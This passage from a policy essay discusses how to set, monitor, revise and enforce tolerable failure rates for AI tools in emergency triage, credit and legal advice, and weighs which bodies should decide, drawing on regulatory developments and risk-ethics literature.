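*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this loss of skill happens. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

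The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so the patients or the work may also have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months also seems short for experts to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get used to waiting for a prompt.

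The date of the baseline can change how an AI tool is judged. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about 3 points more than the same centres found without AI in the same period, and about 3 points less than they found before AI arrived. Neither difference is statistically clear, but a hospital could cite the first to praise the system or the second to condemn it. A service can guard against this by measuring its staff's performance before it introduces a tool and keeping that figure as the standard. It can also have staff handle some calls without the tool, to keep them in practice and check whether their own failure rate has changed.

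Non-inferiority margins can also let standards slip. Suppose nurses miss 8% of emergencies, the margin is 2 percentage points, and the supplier tests the first version against nurses and each later version against the one before it. If every version is 1 point worse than its comparator, each can pass a trial with 10,000 emergencies in each arm, and the fifth will miss 13%. Drug researchers, who can face the same problem when they test each new treatment against the previous one, call it "bio-creep".

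Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules that did not control errors over the whole series of updates. They also designed rules that limit bad approvals across the series while still approving most of the useful updates. Their method assumes that the patient population stays constant, so it protects against bad updates but not against drift from other causes. The simplest protection is to test every version against the original 8% as well as its predecessor. In the example, the second version would then fail.

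ALARP is better at lowering the limit. If a cheaper safeguard appears, the duty-holder has to adopt it, even if the failure rate hasn't changed. HSE also generally rejects the argument that a firm may remove a working safeguard because the saving outweighs the added risk. But the law is vague about timing. British regulations require employers to review a risk assessment when they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid or when there has been a significant change. Nobody will have reason to suspect a rise of 0.1 points a month unless someone is already counting failures. The safety case therefore needs a review date and a monitoring plan with a stated alarm threshold.

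A citizens' panel disbands after setting its limit. The 40 members in the earlier example chose 6%, but they would not be there to object if the tool reached 7%. Their limit might also no longer reflect what they would choose if the hospital became so crowded that each needless visit did twice as much harm. One solution is a standing panel, like the permanent citizens' council that the German-speaking community of Belgium has had since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and leave in groups, so some always remember the earlier discussions. A health service could more cheaply recall its panel every two years, or sooner if the harm from either error changes by an amount fixed in advance.

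If a regulator sets the limit at 5%, it stays at 5% even if the nurses lose skill or the panel disbands, which is an advantage when other conditions are changing. But the limit protects no one if the system was tested only before launch. The regulator also has to say who pays for the monthly audit and make sure that the supplier doesn't select the cases.

### Rules for systems that keep changing

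Under a 2022 amendment to US law, medical device manufacturers can agree some updates with the FDA in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. FDA guidance from December 2024 says the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

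For a triage tool, the plan might allow retraining on new calls if each version misses no more than 5% of emergencies in test cases kept out of its training. This approach addresses bio-creep well if the standard stays fixed. It works less well for a tool built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't plan for changes it doesn't control. The manufacturer would have to keep using a fixed version of the model or test every replacement as a new system. A plan for updates also does little for a tool that nobody updates while its callers change.

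In September 2026 Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in use, instead of a single approval. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe and effective with real patients. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates.

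Someone would still have to decide when a tool no longer needs supervision. A supervised trial would need about 2,700 emergencies to show that a tool missing 4% of them meets a 5% limit, which would take more than two years at 100 emergencies a month. The trial could also make the tool look safer than it is, because staff are likely to check it most carefully while it is new. The MHRA's own trials led it to recommend monitoring human oversight as well as the software.

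HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes other proposals, for more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital does. Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants the MHRA to make it possible to identify which version of a device is in use. Otherwise, a hospital whose missed cases rise in March may be unable to tell whether a February update was responsible.

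Enforcement has been weakest where drift is hardest to detect. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, told the MHRA that traditional enforcement targets tangible failures, whereas misleading outputs, excessive trust and drift do harm indirectly and need performance monitoring. As a trade body, ABHI has no obvious interest in exaggerating the need for checks. The Commission found that many AI products are on the market as Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, on the manufacturer's own declaration. These products may have no independent initial measurement against which to detect a decline.

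The government has accepted the recommendations but has yet to provide most of the detail. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that its target is December 2026 for draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices and spring 2027 for a full timetable. It has promised only to "explore" staged authorisation. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. For a small clinic, auditing 200 emergencies a month could easily be harder than installing the tool.

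Credit and legal advice have less guidance on slow degradation. SR 26-2 leaves American banks to decide how much decline in performance should trigger action, and a company that offers tenants a legal chatbot may have no duty to measure the quality of its answers.

### When to change the limit instead of the system

A service whose tool is over the limit may be tempted to raise the limit, and sometimes that is justified. If a new illness makes emergencies much harder to recognise and the best available system misses 7%, keeping the limit at 5% would leave callers with something worse. The limit should become stricter when a better tool exists or emergencies have become more common. If the number of emergencies doubles and the tool still misses 5%, twice as many people are harmed.

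A good reason to loosen the limit can be hard to tell from an excuse. A service could require any such proposal to include evidence on every available system, such as a retest of the nurses and a rival tool on the same recent calls. If all of them have got worse, the cases have probably become harder. If only the current tool has, the service should fix or replace it. The service should also publish the old limit next to the new one, with the number of extra missed emergencies it expects each year.

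### Stopping a system

Whoever is in charge when the alarm sounds needs the power to act without waiting for a meeting. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. In England, safety standards for health software already require organisations to have a clinical safety officer, who would be well suited to hold this power. Once its postponed duties apply, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

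The supplier should not decide alone whether to shut the system down, since it loses money during a shutdown. But it may be the first to notice a decline, because it sees results from every customer. Its contract should require it to warn all customers when one reports a serious decline.

The trigger should depend on the kind of failure. A cumulative sum chart suits a gradual rise in ordinary misses. A single event can be enough if it suggests a flaw that will repeat. For example, a tool that was updated the night before might tell someone with obvious stroke symptoms to wait. Any nurse should be able to take such calls away from the tool at once, and the safety officer can decide afterwards whether the tool should handle them again.

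Turning a system off can also make things worse. If the tool has declined to 7% and the nurses who would replace it miss 8%, a service with 20,000 emergencies a year would miss about 17 more for each month of the pause. There may also be too few nurses left to answer the phone. The service therefore has to choose a replacement before it needs one, and the best choice depends on the cause:

| What has changed | First response | Main cost |
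|---|---|---|
| The supplier's update made the tool worse | Go back to the previous version | Losing any improvements in the update |
| New kinds of caller | Lower the cut-off while the developer retrains the tool | More needless hospital visits |
| Nurses check the tool less carefully | Have them assess some calls before seeing its answer | Staff time |
| The law has changed | Stop answering on that topic and refer people to an adviser | Some people get no answer |

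A lender can't easily stop taking applications, but it can return to an older model or have staff review borderline cases. If a recession caused the drift, it may affect the older model too, so the lender should test that model on recent loans first.

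## Deciding who has the final say

A hospital's safety officer may have the power to switch off a failing triage tool, but someone else probably chose the limit that it broke, and a third party may have decided which calls count as missed emergencies. Setting a tolerable failure rate involves at least five decisions, which different bodies can make:

1. What counts as a failure, for example whether "see a doctor within two days" is a wrong answer for someone with worsening asthma.
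2. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.
3. The limit itself.
4. Whether a system meets the limit, which includes choosing the test cases.
5. When to change the limit or stop the system.

Whoever defines failure can undo the other decisions. The five Swedish hospitals described earlier met a 5% limit on under-triage when it was measured by the usual formula, but they failed to call a full team for 54% of severely injured patients.

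Two bodies can't make the second and third decisions independently, because with a given tool one decision largely settles the other. In the earlier example of a 40-member panel, the median member would accept 45 needless visits to avoid one missed emergency but not 100, which led to a limit of 6%. If a regulator then imposed 5%, the service would have to use the next setting, at 100 extra visits for each emergency caught, a trade-off the median member had rejected. One body has to have the final say, and it is better to settle which before they disagree.

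Checking compliance with a limit is easier to separate from value judgments than setting the limit is. Fischhoff (1994) points out in *Acceptable Risk* that regulators who fix a level of risk settle the questions of value when they set it, so technical staff can monitor compliance without making political and ethical decisions case by case. For example, an auditor can test whether a tool stays within a 5% failure limit without having an opinion on whether 5% is right.

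### The candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Answers to | Bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best, local conditions poorly | Profits from sales | Customers, shareholders | Rarely |
| Hospital, lender or law firm | Knows its own patients or clients | Saves money by using the system | Regulators, courts | A lender bears defaults but few costs of wrongful refusals |
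| Profession | Knows the work and its usual errors | May protect members' jobs | Mostly its members | Rarely |
| Regulator | Sees many organisations, may lack engineers | Gets more blame for visible deaths than for delay | Legislature, courts | No |
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | Lobbying | Voters | No |
| Courts | Detailed knowledge of one case | Little | Higher courts, legislature | No |
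| Insurers | Records of claims | Lose money only on harms that lead to claims | Shareholders, regulators | Pay for some of it |
| Affected people | Know the harm, not the system | May overlook harm to others | Nobody | Yes |

The people harmed by a system's failures usually know the least about it. The developer understands it best but gains from a loose limit on failures. A profession's motives can be hard to determine. If a bar association demanded that legal chatbots be right 99.9% of the time, the rule would protect clients from bad advice, but it would also protect lawyers from competition.

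A company can also divide the decisions internally. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models give each risk an owner, have the board oversee senior managers, and set up an independent audit function to challenge both. This would make honest verification more likely, but everyone involved would still depend on the developer's success.

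### The case for firms and professions

Whether a limit saves lives can depend on local conditions that hospitals are more likely than the regulator to know. In the panel example, tightening the limit from 6% to 4% avoids 100 missed emergencies and adds 10,000 needless visits. On the earlier assumptions about deaths from missed emergencies and crowding, the change prevents two deaths and causes one. At a hospital where crowding is three times as deadly, it prevents two deaths but causes three, so a national limit of 4% would increase deaths there.

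Organisations can also act quickly, as the Michigan hospital committee did when it switched off its sepsis alerts. England's safety standards for health software, by contrast, have stayed the same since 2018.

Competition can correct errors that no authority has measured. The lender in the earlier example loses 300 whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, so a rival with a better model can make money by lending to those people. If ten triage services choose different limits, they can also learn from each other's results, which a single national limit would prevent.

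Professions can set demanding standards without waiting for a law, as the American College of Surgeons did for trauma care.

This is a good argument for giving organisations some discretion, but it works better for hospitals than for developers, because a hospital knows how crowded its wards are and the developer generally does not. The hospital should still have to publish its figures, since any service short of beds could claim that its crowding causes unusually many deaths.

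Competition mainly rewards what buyers can see. A hospital buys the triage tool, and the people who phone in never compare suppliers. Rivals can also lower standards together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable models judge added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when baselines keep moving. The same could happen if triage suppliers aimed only to be no worse than each other.

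### The case for public authority

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes. They use aviation as a model, where the US aviation authority, rather than each company, set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. They say AI developers now set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state a figure, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

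Orwat and colleagues argue that who decides matters even if everyone has the same information. When a court or legislature allows an interference with someone's rights, it is supposed to ask whether the interference serves a public interest and whether a less harmful alternative exists. A company making the same choice weighs the person's rights against its own profit. Orwat and colleagues add that an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, so its errors can reach a large part of the population. They consider this especially serious where people cannot go elsewhere, as with public services and concentrated markets. They would leave the major value choices to democratic processes that include affected people and their elected representatives.

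They are equally doubtful about private standards organisations, which have a large role under the EU's AI Act. Courts have little oversight of them, their procedures are often less transparent than a legislature's, and companies can more easily afford to take part than patients' groups can. Fraser and Bello y Villarino have similar doubts and would rely on input from affected groups, with guidance from expert regulators.

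These objections are strong when a standards committee decides how many missed emergencies are acceptable, but much weaker when it writes a test protocol, a task for which engineers and clinicians have the right skills. Even then, someone outside the committee should check which cases it counts in the denominator of the failure rate.

Giving a regulator more expertise can also make it harder to oversee. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in American government since 1887. New technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes it harder for generalists in the courts and Congress to oversee them. The law has responded with more procedural requirements, which Caputo argues have made agencies less capable without ensuring democratic control. A regulator with enough engineers to test a triage model might likewise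 make choices about avoidable deaths that few legislators could follow. Dividing the decision would help, because legislators and members of the public can understand a choice between one missed emergency and 50 needless visits, and can leave the testing to specialists.

### Whether people accept a risk by taking it

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the risks people accept from what they already do. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with rough estimates of the benefit for activities such as driving, flying and skiing. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. On this view, a patient who has no other service available deserves a much stricter limit than someone who tries a health chatbot out of curiosity.

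The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted that behaviour shows what people find acceptable, and in 1978 they published a survey that asked people directly. Respondents thought many existing risks were too high, so they were tolerating risks they did not approve of. Dread and unfamiliarity also shaped their answers. A repeat of the survey almost 40 years later found nearly the same ranking of risks, although dread had become more influential and depended more on whether people had chosen the risk.

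Behaviour also depends on the options people have. In Fischhoff's 1994 article, a worker chooses to live beside a factory, despite the risk, for the cheap housing and short commute. A child faces the same risk without having chosen it, because the parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived.

When an area has only one triage service, the number of calls patients make to it doesn't show what failure rate they would accept. A borrower who was refused credit chose to apply, but probably didn't know how often the lender's model was wrong. Going to another lender is a real choice only if that lender uses different data or a different model. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may use the same chatbot as a company's lawyer, but the lawyer can check the answer and has other sources.

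Starr's finding suggests a stricter limit for the tenant than for the lawyer. But a strict limit may stop the chatbot from answering, which would leave the tenant without help. The tenant's lack of choice is therefore at least as good a reason to fund another source of help as to tighten the limit.

Fischhoff proposes a different test, which accepts a technology only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis lets large gains for some people justify losses for others, even if no one compensates the losers. Suppose nurses miss 8% of emergencies in both groups, while the earlier tool misses 4% in group A and 14% in group B. The tool misses fewer emergencies overall (50 in every 1,000 instead of 80), but it fails Fischhoff's test unless shorter waits or some other benefit makes up for group B's extra risk.

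Taken literally, the test would let one badly affected person block almost anything. Fischhoff treats it as a starting point for a political process. A company whose technology fails the test would have to improve it or explain why it deserves an exception, and opponents of a technology that passes would have to argue for a stricter standard.

### Risk as part of a fair system

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks when someone may override it. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The company can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson argues that a rational person could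 still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

Requiring everyone's consent would not work, since any resident could then stop all driving in their town. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed would not work either, because other people's driving is mostly of no use to them. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Drivers accept danger from each other, and someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another. But this could also allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work for a tiny gain. His final rule allows a risk only if it is part of an equitable social system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

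For patients with no other service, this rule requires more than a tool that is better than nothing. Suppose wealthy districts keep their nurses and poor ones get only the tool. The tool may help residents of the poor districts, but they do not get a fair share of what the health system offers. Withdrawing it would make them worse off, so the rule is a reason to keep the tool and pay for nurses to call back the people it tells to wait.

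A refused borrower can be part of a fair system if they can borrow elsewhere and the lender's accuracy keeps interest rates down. The rule protects someone whom every lender refuses because of the same thin credit file, since they bear the errors repeatedly and never get a loan. For people who cannot afford a lawyer, the worry is that paying clients get answers a lawyer has checked while everyone else gets unchecked ones, which looks a lot like Hansson's society with two classes.

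Hansson calls the rule a preliminary proposal, and much depends on what "equitable" means. Two people could accept the rule and still disagree about whether a triage tool may miss 4% or 6% of emergencies.

### Fair procedures when people disagree

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on this kind of disagreement in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. They did not expect people to agree on the right answer, so they looked for conditions under which those who lost could still regard the decision as fair. They argued that the decision-maker should publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and let people challenge a decision and bring new evidence. Their fourth condition was that someone enforce the other three.

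A triage service could meet them by publishing its 6% limit and the bed shortage that led to it, and by reopening the question when a patients' group brings better figures. But an appeal is too slow to help someone having a heart attack, so callers also need a quick way to reach a nurse.

Appeals suit the refused borrower much better, because supplying a missing payslip may change the result within days. The condition on reasons is harder for a lender to meet. Refused applicants could accept the justification that too many defaults would threaten the lender's survival or raise interest rates for others, but they have less reason to accept that reviewing borderline cases would slightly reduce its profit as a justification.

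Someone who can't afford a lawyer may never learn that a chatbot's answer was wrong, and so may never appeal. Enforcing a failure rate for legal advice therefore depends on expert checks, which someone has to fund.

Critics often say that the conditions do too little about power. An organisation can publish its reasons and hear every appeal without changing anything, and it may also decide which reasons count as relevant. Researchers who studied Canadian hospitals proposed a fifth condition, requiring the organisation to try to reduce differences in power between participants. For a limit on AI errors, that could mean paying a tenants' group to hire its own statistician.

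### Courts and insurers

Courts can overrule both firms and professions. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, which leaves much of the decision to the profession. Since *Bolitho* (1997), judges may reject professional opinion that has no logical basis. An American court had already gone further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs had reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. By similar reasoning, a court could find a triage service negligent for having no nurse call-back even if no other service had one.

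Judges are less suited to setting a failure rate because they usually decide whether one organisation behaved reasonably in one case. Even a tool that misses only 1% of emergencies will harm some people, and judges see those people but not the ones it saved.

A court may also reject statistical judgments about people, whatever their error rate. Orwat and colleagues describe a Finnish tribunal decision about automated credit scoring, one of the first such discrimination cases in Europe. The tribunal objected both to using protected characteristics and to judging an applicant's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. If courts generally accepted the second objection, a lender could not defend its model simply by showing that it was rarely wrong.

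Before anyone is hurt, insurers can charge more for a risky system or refuse to cover it. They can also inspect the systems they cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to check the boilers it insured. An insurer that covered many triage services could similarly compare their failure rates and demand monthly audits.

This works only for harms that lead to claims. Suppose the legal chatbot in the earlier example gives its 10,000 wrong answers in a year, and each costs the user £1,000 on average, for a total of £10 million. If only the 1 in 500 users who notice the mistake win compensation, the insurer pays £20,000. Halving the error rate would save users £5 million but the insurer only £10,000, so the premium gives the company almost no reason to improve.

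### Why the answer differs between the three fields

An example from Hansson helps explain why courts and insurers are more useful in some fields than others. Three chemicals each harm 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which is impossible to distinguish from chance.

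Missed emergencies can often be traced, since hospital records can connect a heart attack to an earlier call. Wrongful credit refusals are harder to trace. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants can show roughly how many would have repaid, but not which of the others would have. Bad legal advice can be hard to detect because a tenant who loses after a wrong answer looks like any other tenant who lost. Expert checks would reveal the wrong answers, though not always which of them changed the result. A public authority has to do more to get harms counted when they are harder to see.

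When someone has to intervene depends partly on whether the error can be reversed. Nobody can undo a death, so a triage tool needs a failure limit set by an outside body before launch and a person on site who can stop it. A lender can often reverse a refusal within days, so it is safer to give lenders some freedom over their limit if they offer a prompt review. Legal errors vary in how easily they can be fixed. A lawyer can correct a bad draft, but a tenant who misses a court deadline may lose their home.

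Given how much choice people have in each field, a reasonable division might be:

| Decision | Triage | Credit | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Regulator, with clinicians and patients | Regulator, which must include wrongful refusals | Regulator, with lawyers and advice charities |
| Exchange rate between errors | Public panel with extra members from high-risk groups | Legislature, after hearing from borrowers | People without lawyers for public services, law firms for their own tools |
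| Limit | Regulator, with exceptions for hospitals that publish evidence | Lender, below a public ceiling on wrongful refusals | Regulator for public services, law firms for their own tools |
| Verification | Independent auditor using hospital records | Regulator, using a random sample of refused applicants | Independent lawyers who check a sample of answers |
| Stopping the system | Hospital at once, regulator nationally | Lender or regulator | Provider or regulator |

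The division of authority is least certain for credit. Checking a ceiling on wrongful refusals requires lending to a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be refused, which leaves some of them with debts they can't repay. A legislature might reasonably decide that a better appeals process would do more good. In legal advice, the regulator should consult whoever funds free advice lines before setting a limit, because a strict limit will send more tenants to those lines.
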